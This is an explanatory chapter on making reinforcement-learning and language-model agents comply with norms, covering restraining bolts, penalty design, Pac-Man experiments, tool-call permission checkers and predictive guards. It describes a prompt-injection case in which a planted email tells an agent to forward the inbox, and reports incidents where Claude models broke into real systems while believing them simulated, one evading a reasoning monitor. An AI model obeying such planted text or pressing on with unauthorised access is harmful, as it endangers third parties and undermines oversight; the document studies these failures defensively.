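The idea of combining extra rewards with the state of an automaton comes from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018). A restraining bolt, named after a device in *Star Wars* that limits what a droid can do, is a set of temporal formulas, each with a reward. It updates the automata using sensors separate from the agent's. After each move, the agent receives the current state of each automaton and the reward for any formula that its behaviour now satisfies.

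One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot cannot tell guests apart or remember who has had what, so by itself it learns only to bring something to somebody. The bolt specifies that each guest should get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors should get no alcohol. The bolt has the sensors for identity and age, and it passes only the automaton's state to the robot.

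De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can find the best policy for the combined rewards if it treats the agent's state and the automaton states as one combined state. The proof relies on this combined state being enough to predict what happens next, which may not be true at the party if guests move around and only the bolt can detect which of them are minors.

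Neither the agent nor the bolt has a model of the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the agent therefore can't predict what an action will do, even though it has the automaton's state.

De Giacomo and colleagues trained agents, for example, to clear the bricks in the game Breakout column by column from left to right. Training took five minutes when the agent could fire at the bricks. It took an hour, with slightly fewer bricks, when the agent could only bounce the ball. The researchers chose the time limits so that training would always find a compliant policy, so the experiments are better evidence that agents can learn such norms than of how reliably they learn them. To speed up learning, the bolt gave part of the reward as the automaton advanced, instead of giving it all once the whole formula was true.

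### Why compliance should not earn a reward

Rewarding an agent for complying with a norm can encourage it to waste time. An article on AIhub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car complies with this rule at every moment when no pedestrians are there. If the car is rewarded for each such moment, it can earn more by taking longer to finish its trip.

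Deadline obligations have the same problem. A merchant who must reach the market before sunset does not break the norm until sunset, even by sitting at home. A restraining bolt that checks the norm after every move would therefore reward the merchant for every move before sunset, including staying at home.

Adjusting the reward cannot always fix the problem. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, gives an example. A merchant is in an area where bandits attack, and a norm forbids cutting wood. Collecting ore or wood earns 50 points, and unloading each item at the market earns 100. The merchant can also stay and keep trying to escape from the bandits, which never works. After 15 attempts the run ends with a loss of 50 points.

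The table gives the value of each course of action with a discount factor of 0.9. In the middle column, the merchant earns r points for every step without a violation. In the last column, it loses r points for a violation and earns nothing for compliance.

| What the merchant does | Value with rewards for compliance | Value with penalties for violations |
|---|---|---|
| sells only ore | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
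| sells ore and wood | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66r |
| stays with the bandits | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

If compliance earns a reward r, the merchant will avoid cutting wood only if r is above 103.14, and will leave the bandits and go to the market only if r is below 59.99. No reward meets both conditions, so the merchant either cuts wood or stays with the bandits. With penalties, staying with the bandits is never better than selling ore, and any penalty above 103.14 keeps the merchant from cutting wood.

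A different discount factor could make the rewards work, but Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned it for the agent's main task. De Giacomo and colleagues also allow the reward for satisfying a formula to be given only at the end of an episode, which would remove the incentive to take longer. However, if a rule has to hold throughout the episode, the agent would receive no reward after one violation, so it would have no reason to avoid a second.

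Neufeld and colleagues therefore reverse the method. In a *normative restraining bolt*, each formula describes a violation, and the agent loses points when its behaviour satisfies the formula. The automaton then resets so that it can detect further violations. It returns to its initial state for a deadline obligation, and to the state just before the violation for a maintenance obligation.

The reset mattered in a test where the merchant could not avoid a first bandit area but could avoid a second. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area too, because it would have received the penalty either way.

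In the deadline test, the merchant lost 50 points if it did not reach the market before sunset. After 5,000 training episodes, it took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

Penalties don't remove every incentive to delay. If every route to the goal involves a violation and staying put does not, a large enough penalty will keep the agent where it is.

### Deriving penalties from priorities

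A merchant in a later experiment was not allowed to enter bandit areas but could not get to the market without crossing one. With only this ban, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, added an obligation to reach the market before sunset and gave it priority over the ban. The merchant should then cross the first bandit area, which it can't avoid, but stay out of a second one that it can, even though the route through the second has more resources.

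In this 2025 version of the method, the designer only has to rank the norms, and a program works out the penalties:

- The program finds the policies that are best for some choice of penalties, and computes how much task reward each one earns and how often it violates each norm.
- From these, it picks the policies with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm. Among those, it picks the ones with the fewest violations of the next norm, and so on. Task reward comes last.
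- It then calculates the smallest penalties for which the chosen policy has the highest total value.

For the merchant, the penalties came to 15.5 points for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a bandit area. The deadline norm has the smaller penalty even though it is more important, because a penalty only has to be large enough to change the agent's choice, and the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, where it can sell its goods. With these penalties, it crossed the first area, avoided the second and arrived before sunset.

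Neufeld and colleagues prove that the best policy under these penalties minimises violations in order of priority, with later violations counting for less because of discounting. The guarantee does not apply to an agent that is still learning.

The agent can learn without a model, but calculating the penalties involves value iteration, which uses the transition probabilities, so somebody still needs a model before training starts. For the merchant's two norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

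In this version, the agent learns separate action values for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining. In one test, permission to cut some wood took effect only after 15 steps, and the merchant left the first tree alone but used the second.

### Learning the deadline norm in Pac-Man

The 2026 study by Neufeld and colleagues applies normative restraining bolts to agents with neural networks. The agents move through a maze of 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. The highest possible score is 1,795 points, including 800 for eating ghosts.

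Computing the penalties from a ranking was not feasible in an environment of this size. Neufeld and colleagues also had doubts about strict rankings, under which a self-driving car that must avoid collisions would never leave the garage, much like the Pac-Man that stayed at its starting position. They therefore searched for penalties by training agents with different values and rating the results:

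rating = average score ÷ highest possible score + sum over all norms of bʷ × (1 − violations ÷ highest possible number of violations)

Here w is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The value of b is set to 10, so a norm counts ten times as much as a norm one rank below it. A larger b brings the rating closer to a strict ranking.

Setting the penalties without a model required a search, which tried 100 combinations for each set of norms and trained five agents with each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search with such agents takes about 2,500 core-hours for each set of norms.

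Neufeld and colleagues used two model-free methods, a deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents received 83 features of the game, such as the score and the positions of the ghosts, together with the automaton states. Each row of the table is an average over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

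| Norms | Method and training steps | Deadline missed | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN, 20 million | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO, 20 million | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN, 2.5 million | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO, 5 million | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | DQN, 20 million | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
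| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO, 10 million | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both, deadline first | DQN, 20 million | 41% | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Both, deadline first | PPO, 20 million | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

The first two rows show how often agents without the norms would have violated them. The ban on eating ghosts reduced the number of ghosts eaten by more than 99%. The deadline norm took two to eight times as much training, and the agents still missed the deadline in 6% to 12% of games.

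The agents had more trouble with the deadline than with the ban, even though eating ghosts earns points and the task reward therefore favours meeting the deadline and breaking the ban. The delay before the penalty probably explains part of the difference. Meeting the deadline also takes more skill, because Pac-Man has to reach a power pellet and then catch a moving ghost, while a vegan Pac-Man only has to avoid scared ghosts. The study does not separate these two explanations.

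When both norms apply, Pac-Man can't reach a score of 100 without violating one of them. Since the deadline has priority, it should eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game. It ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% it ate a ghost but still missed the deadline.

The DQN agents handled the conflict badly. They missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. The remaining games, at least half of the total, count as compliant with both norms, but Pac-Man achieved very little in them. The score can never have reached 100 in these games, either because Pac-Man held back or because a ghost caught it first.

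The conflict mostly disappears if Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost. DQN then won 89% of its games, missed the deadline in 17%, and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. With another set of penalties, the same method missed the deadline in 8% of games and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game. Even a search over 100 combinations can therefore select penalties that are far from the best.

### Training from images

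Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of the 83 features. Under the ban on eating ghosts, these agents ate an average of 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under the deadline norm alone, they missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, but the best of them did about as well as the agents trained on features.

Training failed when the agents had to learn from images and the two norms conflicted. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delayed penalty. The agent receives a penalty as soon as it eats a ghost, but it receives the penalty for not eating one only when the score reaches 100, so it has difficulty learning what caused the penalty.

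They suggest *reward shaping*, which gives the agent part of a reward or penalty earlier, as De Giacomo and colleagues did in Breakout, but they expect it to need adapting. The Breakout automaton advances with each column of bricks, so a designer can give part of the reward at each advance. The automaton for the hungry norm stays in "pending" from the start of the game until Pac-Man either eats a ghost or misses the deadline. To reward progress in between, a designer would have to decide what counts as progress, such as getting closer to a power pellet.

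Even the agents that learned from images received the correct automaton states. Outside a game, a program would have to recognise from its sensors whether the equivalent of eating a ghost had happened. Neufeld and colleagues warn that mistakes here would cause undeserved or missing penalties, which could slow learning and make the final policy worse.

### Comparison with planning

The study compares its agents with the two planning methods described earlier: Adam and Eiter's policy repairs and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' OFTEN-DEEPRL. The "vegetarian" norm again allows eating the blue ghost.

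| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: games won | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalties | 0.005 | 89% | 0.024 | 88% |
| DQN with penalties | 0.009 | 93% | 0.053 | 90% |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 0.03 | 88% |
| Policy repairs | 0.19 | 88% | 0.05 | 74% |

Under the vegan norm, the model-free agents had by far the fewest violations, although nobody had told them how ghosts move. This is strong evidence that agents without a model can comply with norms that are not action-local.

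The results for the vegetarian norm were much closer, and OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than DQN. PPO had the fewest, but partly because it often avoided both ghosts. It ate an average of 0.73 blue ghosts per game, which the norm permits, compared with 1.90 for DQN, and had a lower average score than either DQN or OFTEN-DEEPRL.

The table covers only trained agents. Neufeld and colleagues don't report how many ghosts the agents ate during training, and an agent that learns from penalties has to eat some. If a game lasts about 100 moves, 2.5 million steps correspond to 25,000 games. An agent that ate one ghost per game in the first tenth of these games would commit 2,500 violations. At the final rate of 0.009 per game, it would take almost 280,000 games to commit another 2,500.

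Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents trained on more experience than the planning methods used. The search for penalties added to this. For the vegan norm, 500 agents trained for 2.5 million steps each, a total of 1.25 billion steps, before the final agents started training. The figures for the planning methods come from the earlier paper by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, so differences in the set-up may also have affected the results.

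A planner can also apply a new norm as soon as someone writes it down. Adam and Eiter intended their repairs to keep an agent running when new norms emerge after training, until a retrained policy is ready. That retrained policy could be one learned from penalties.

There is no comparison for the deadline norm because both planning methods handle only maintenance obligations. Adding a rule for deadlines would not be enough to extend them. Adam and Eiter's planner looked at most six moves ahead, and Pac-Man can gain at most 54 points from food in six moves. A planner with this horizon would find no possible violation until the score was at least 46, and by then the nearest power pellet might be out of reach. It could still prevent a violation by keeping Pac-Man away from food, but Pac-Man would then be stuck below 100 points.

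## Rules for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*. The model writes the name of a tool, such as "send email" or "delete", and its arguments, such as an address or a file path. A program then carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. Action masking checks every action before the agent chooses, which works in Pac-Man because there are only five moves. An agent with an email tool can send any text to any address, so a checker can't go through all the possible calls in advance. Instead, it waits for the model to propose a call and then allows or blocks it.

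### How a permission rule works

Suppose an agent looks after a company's shared drive. It may delete the folder "accounts" only for the owner of the drive, and only if it has backed the folder up since the last change. A programmer could write this as:

forbid delete(path) if the path is "accounts" or lies inside it, unless the user is the owner and the record shows a backup later than the last change

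| Proposed call | User | Record so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete(drafts) | employee | no backup | allow |
| delete(accounts/2024) | employee | backup, no later change | block |
| delete(accounts) | owner | no backup | block |
| delete(accounts) | owner | backup, then a change | block |
| delete(accounts) | owner | backup, no later change | allow |

The checker looks up the rules for the tool "delete", inserts the path from the call, and reads the user's role and the record. This norm is history-dependent because the checker uses the record, but no verdict in the table requires a prediction.

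*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call in roughly this way. It tests the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the rules for each task. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" says. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that also allow reading emails and posting on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a narrower rule allows posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent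 tries to obey, the checker blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, but the agent can still post the summary.

The planted instruction could also mislead the model that writes the rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one. Changes that allow no new actions take effect immediately, and any others need approval.

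Shi and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a collection of everyday tasks, such as banking and email, with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without the rules and 1.0% with them, and the agents still completed about as many tasks. On a second test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software automatically approved every change that widened the rules. When a person reviewed those changes on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The rules also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, lowering the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

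These guarantees cover only what the rules express. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend heavily on handwritten policies being correct and complete. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the program asks the user to confirm. The conditions can refer to the user's request, the record so far and the proposed action.

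Wang and colleagues tested an agent that writes and runs Python code on 750 risky instructions. It wrote a program for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, or about one in six. Every instruction in the test was risky, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

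In a simulated household, handwritten rules stopped the agent from carrying out any of the hazardous instructions. The agent completed 54% of the safe tasks with the rules and 59% without them. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds for code, where whole runs lasted about 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for household tasks, where they lasted about 10 seconds.

### Deleting a folder and losing data

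If an agent can delete things only with the "delete" tool, a checker can enforce "do not delete this folder" by comparing paths. If the agent can also run commands, it may empty the folder with a script called "tidy up", so the checker has to predict what the script will do. One method Wang and colleagues suggest is to search the code for deletion commands, but this can miss a command that the script assembles as it runs.

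The check works better in the operating system, which receives a separate request for each deletion, no matter which script it comes from. At that level, "delete" is again one of the available actions, so the norm is action-local.

Moving the check doesn't help with "do not cause data loss". Suppose agents in two offices with identical computers and records switch off the nightly backup to free up disk space. The next day, the disk in one office fails and a day's work is lost, while nothing happens in the other. As with Opentown and Shuttown, a checker that makes no prediction will be wrong about one of the offices.

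A ban on deletion is a poor substitute for this norm. It stops the agent from deleting files that exist elsewhere, which would lose nothing, but allows it to overwrite the only copy of a report. A designer can forbid particular risky calls, such as switching off backups, but has to think of them beforehand. Wang and colleagues' household rules include a list of this kind, which allows the agent to pour water only onto objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. The checker only has to look up the object, because whoever wrote the list already predicted which objects water would damage.

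### Forecasting from recorded runs

Some guards make the prediction while the agent is working. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first called Pro2Guard, use the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has three steps:

- The designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
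- A program records the agent's runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these cases, or 17%.
- At every step of a new run, the program computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

This probability is 1 minus the violation probability. The counts don't include the agent's actions, so the forecast assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. The program can respond by stopping the task or adding a warning to the agent's prompt. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o mini in a simulated household.

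| Response | Intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent removed 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed tasks. Issuing a warning instead removed 65% of the unsafe runs and kept 80% of the completed tasks, so many of the stopped runs could probably have ended well.

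Wang, Wei and colleagues measured a monitor's false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, whose software contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe drives, and its average warning before a violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. With a threshold of 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe cases. With a threshold of 0.7, its longest average warning was 38.66 seconds, but it raised false alarms in every safe case.

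The forecast took about a tenth of a second for the car and less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent, where the program had computed the probabilities in advance. Each model was based on only 30 recorded runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would require at least 185 runs.

### Asking a language model what will happen

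Recorded runs are of little use for a task that the agent has never done. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to predict how each proposed action will change the screen and affect the rest of the task. The model also identifies any written safety policy that the action would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose another action. *SeerGuard* (2026), which is for agents that operate phones, combines similar predictions with a check of the user's instructions.

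In one SafePred example, an agent setting up a software project changes the computer's own version of Python to get the code to run. The code then runs, but other services that rely on the old version stop working, and repairing this may mean reinstalling the system. A guard that looks only at the present state and the proposed action would probably allow the change.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with the safety policies from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which tests web agents with planted instructions, it raised the share from 55% to 98%. Agents also completed more tasks on both. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps in a labelled set from WASP. It made runs about three times as long, as did an earlier guard that checks only the present.

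These results are weaker evidence about delayed harm than they look. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as immediate risks. They classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, but the unguarded agent complied in 41 of those, so SafePred could improve on only three. With a general safety reminder in its prompt, the agent also complied in all 44, although it completed only one of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing test sets contain few delayed harms.

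Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in a later comparison, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which tested four models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The table compares agents without predictions to agents whose actions a guard could block based on predictions. Office scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Office: safety score | Office: completion score | Household: tasks completed safely |
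|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard improved safety in the office tasks for every model, but in the household it clearly helped only Gemini. It used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the office tasks and three times as many in the household. When agents could ask for predictions but were free to ignore them, the office safety score rose for two models and fell for the other two.

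Poor forecasts were part of the problem. Several of the predictor models that Zhao and colleagues tested missed many more of the risks beyond the next action than of the risks in the next action itself. Their overall accuracy could still look good, because most steps are harmless and a model that always predicts "safe" is usually right.

The safety gains also didn't depend entirely on correct predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the content of the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7. An agent that gets very little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score is of little use without the completion score.

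Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment to see its effects. This gave the guard reliable information about the next step, but violations still occurred later in the run. The same limitation appears in the delivery car's lane, where a correct one-step check at J finds nothing wrong.

### The hard constraints in Claude's constitution

A developer can also train a model to follow norms without any separate checker. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it includes a few *hard constraints*, which both it and a summary on Anthropic's website, *Claude's new constitution*, describe as things Claude should never do. According to Fortune (2026),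 one of these constraints prohibits meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks.

As worded, the hard constraints limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to promote particular outcomes. For example, a ban on assisting with attacks does not require Claude to minimise the number of attacks. Claude can comply by refusing, without predicting what anyone else will do.

This makes it harder to argue Claude out of the constraints. If Claude had to minimise attacks, a user could claim that help with one weapon would prevent a worse attack, and Claude would have to judge whether that was true. Under the ban, Claude can refuse without judging the claim. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep to the hard constraints even if somebody has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. They add that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. And if every hard constraint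 forbids some kind of action, Claude can always comply with all of them at once by refusing.

The drawback is that Claude must refuse even if the user's claim is true. Askell and colleagues accept that rules can lead to poor outcomes when an agent follows them rigidly in situations nobody anticipated. A ban on assistance also doesn't require Claude to do anything about an attack it plays no part in, though its other values may.

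Applying the ban still takes judgement, because the same explanation of a laboratory method may be meaningful assistance to one person and textbook knowledge to another. A trained constraint also does not screen outputs as a filter does, and Askell and colleagues say that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

### When the agent is wrong about the present

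In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The relevant norm, "do not break into a system without permission", is action-local, but complying with it depends on a hidden fact, whether the agent has permission, just as complying with the ban on selling alcohol to anyone under 18 depends on the buyer's age. The same commands are allowed against a practice machine and forbidden against a company's server, regardless of what happens afterwards.

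A permission rule that allows attacks on simulated systems gives the wrong verdict if the checker relies on the agent's mistaken belief that a system is simulated. A forecast based on that belief also fails, because it predicts no harm to real people. The checker needs another source for that fact, and could, for example, compare each target's address with a list of the machines in the exercise. Somebody has to supply that list, and none of the prompts in these incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

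The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable and shared its name with the fictional target. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information about the present would probably have helped it.

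It might not have been enough for Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Making this evidence clearer did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw individual results from the run without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they were reckless about possible harm.

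Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have detected the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. New monitors that can block actions during a run detected this kind of behaviour reliably.

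## Testing whether the agent complies

An agent can finish a test without violations because it was lucky or because it hardly did anything. If it does violate the norm, the number of violations doesn't show whether the filter, the model or the policy caused them. A tester therefore needs more detailed records, and must also test what the agent does when the norm or the environment changes.

### Finding the last chance to comply

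The program should log every state in which the agent had no compliant action left, even if no violation followed. These deadlocks show that the agent acts too late, which often happens when a filter is added to a finished policy.

With a one-step filter, the delivery car logs a deadlock at L2 on every trip through the lane. After 50 trips, it has logged 50 deadlocks but has probably been on the private road only about five times. A tester can therefore find the problem much sooner from the deadlocks than from the violations.

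To trace a deadlock back to a mistake, the tester checks whether another action in the previous state would have avoided it. If not, the tester goes back one more state. At L1 the car could only drive on, but at J it could have taken the detour, so it made the mistake at J. The tester can calculate whether another action would have avoided the deadlock by using a model, or try the action in a simulator that can return to saved states. With only a record of real trips, a person has to judge.

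If most traces end at the same few states, banning one move in each may be enough. If they end at many different states, as they would in Pac-Man's corridors, the agent needs lookahead or training with penalties. When a trace goes back to the start without revealing an alternative, the norms conflict with each other or with the task, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

### Repeating the test with a longer horizon

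The next test checks whether the shield's horizon is too short. The tester repeats the runs from the same starting states with a shield that looks further ahead. If violations fall, the old horizon was part of the problem. If they don't, the model may be wrong, the agent may be misreading its situation, or the violations may be unavoidable.

Compliance can improve suddenly as the horizon grows. In the lane, the car reaches the private road on 10% of trips with a horizon of one or two steps, and never with three. A tester who stopped at two would wrongly conclude that looking ahead doesn't help. Testers can use the traces to determine how far to extend the horizon.

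### Counting harmless actions that the filter blocked

A car that never leaves the depot has a perfect compliance record, so the record alone can't show whether an agent is too cautious. To find out, the tester runs each blocked action in a copy of the environment and sees what happens.

If an action's result depends on chance, the tester should run it many times and compare the share of violations with the limit in the norm. The lane is harmless in nine runs out of ten, so a single run would probably make it look like a mistake for a shield to block it. Blocking the lane is a mistake if the limit is 15%, but correct if the limit is 5% or the norm allows no risk.

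Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 exceed the limit. The filter blocks those 100 and 20 others. One in six of the blocked actions is therefore acceptable, but the filter blocks only about 2% of the 900 acceptable actions. The first figure matters to someone who has to review every blocked action, and the second matters to someone who wants the agent to get its work done.

These counts can understate the caution, because an agent that trained behind a filter may have learned routes on which the filter rarely intervenes, even if better routes exist. Comparing its results with those of an agent that trained without the filter shows how much the filter reduces performance.

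### Separating training from use

An agent with a low violation rate after training may have committed many violations during it. Suppose one agent learns from penalties and commits 2,000 violations in training, then one per 1,000 trips afterward. Another has a slightly inaccurate shield from the start and commits none in training, then five per 1,000 trips afterward. The second agent has fewer total violations until both have made 500,000 trips after training.

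The tester should also record where each violation happened, because a violation in a simulator may harm nobody. The count of violations during training should include those by agents that the designer trained and discarded, for instance while searching for good penalties. To count violations during use, the tester should run the agent exactly as it will run after release, including any random actions it will still try.

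### What a clean record proves

If the probability of a violation in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 runs, p is 0.299%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer, 0.3%. A fleet could therefore pass this test and still commit about 300 violations in a year of 100,000 trips.

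| Violations in 1,000 runs | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 5 | 1.05% |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a game has no randomness and the tester plays it 1,000 times from the same 30 starting positions, the test contains only 30 different runs.

The test runs also have to include risky situations. If only 20 of 1,000 trips went through the lane and none of them had a violation, the violation rate in the lane could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The tester can start more runs in risky places and then weight the results by how often the agent reaches those places in normal use.

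### Changing the gate

These figures apply only to the conditions in which the tester collected them. In the change test, the tester alters the norm or the environment without retraining the agent, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. This exposes compliance that depends on outdated information.

Suppose the town permanently opens the gate, so the lane always leads to the goal. Three cars have been taking the detour and should now switch to the lane.

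The first car's filter contains a handwritten ban on taking the lane at J, so the car keeps taking the detour until somebody deletes the ban.

The second car has a shield computed from a model. When somebody changes the probability of a shut gate from 0.1 to 0 and recomputes the shield, it allows the lane on the next trip. A shield that learned only from the car's own trips would not update, because none of those trips now go through the lane. Reports from other cars would change the estimate only gradually. If the gate was shut on 30 of 300 old trips and open on 300 new ones, the estimated probability of a shut gate is still 0.05.

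The third car has no filter. It learned with a penalty of 100 points and relies on the resulting values of −13 for the lane and −8 for the detour. Without further learning, it will always take the detour. If it keeps learning and picks a random action 10% of the time, it enters the lane on one trip in twenty. At a learning rate of 0.1, the lane's value rises above −8 after 27 trips through it, or about 540 trips in all.

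The opposite change, shown in the last column of the table, is more dangerous. The gate used to be always open and the cars were used to taking the lane, but now the gate is always shut.

| What controls the choice at J | Gate now always open | Gate now always shut |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten filter | detour until somebody deletes the ban | violation on every trip until somebody adds a ban |
| Shield with updated model | lane allowed at once | lane blocked at once |
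| Shield with old model | detour | violation on every trip |
| Learned values, still learning | lane after 27 trips through it | detour after 9 violations |

A shield that allows the right action doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery agent with one network for finding its route and another for judging the risk of entering a bridge. When the researchers moved a person from the left bridge to the right one, the second network did not detect the new risk. Retraining only that network left the agent unable to reach its destination. The agent learned to use the left bridge after they retrained the route-finding network as well.

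The tester should also change the norm while leaving the gate as it was. Suppose the town now lets delivery cars use the private road. Somebody can remove the road from the forbidden states and recompute the shield. The third car's value of −13 is harder to correct, because it adds −3 for moves to −10 for expected penalties and the car stores only the total. Normative restraining bolts also need retraining when norms change, except in the later version by Neufeld and colleagues, which keeps a separate value for each norm. If the car stored its two values separately, it could drop the −10 and take the lane immediately. But if the gate changed instead, the −10 would be out of date, so an agent can pass the test when the norm changes and fail it when the gate changes.

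### From rats to learning agents

Psychologists developed the change test for animals. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) describes the standard version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it loses interest in food and puts it back in the apparatus. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing the lever, as if the press itself had a stored value. Under others it doesn't, which suggests that rats can also take the result into account. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals respond to the change after moderate training but not after very long training.

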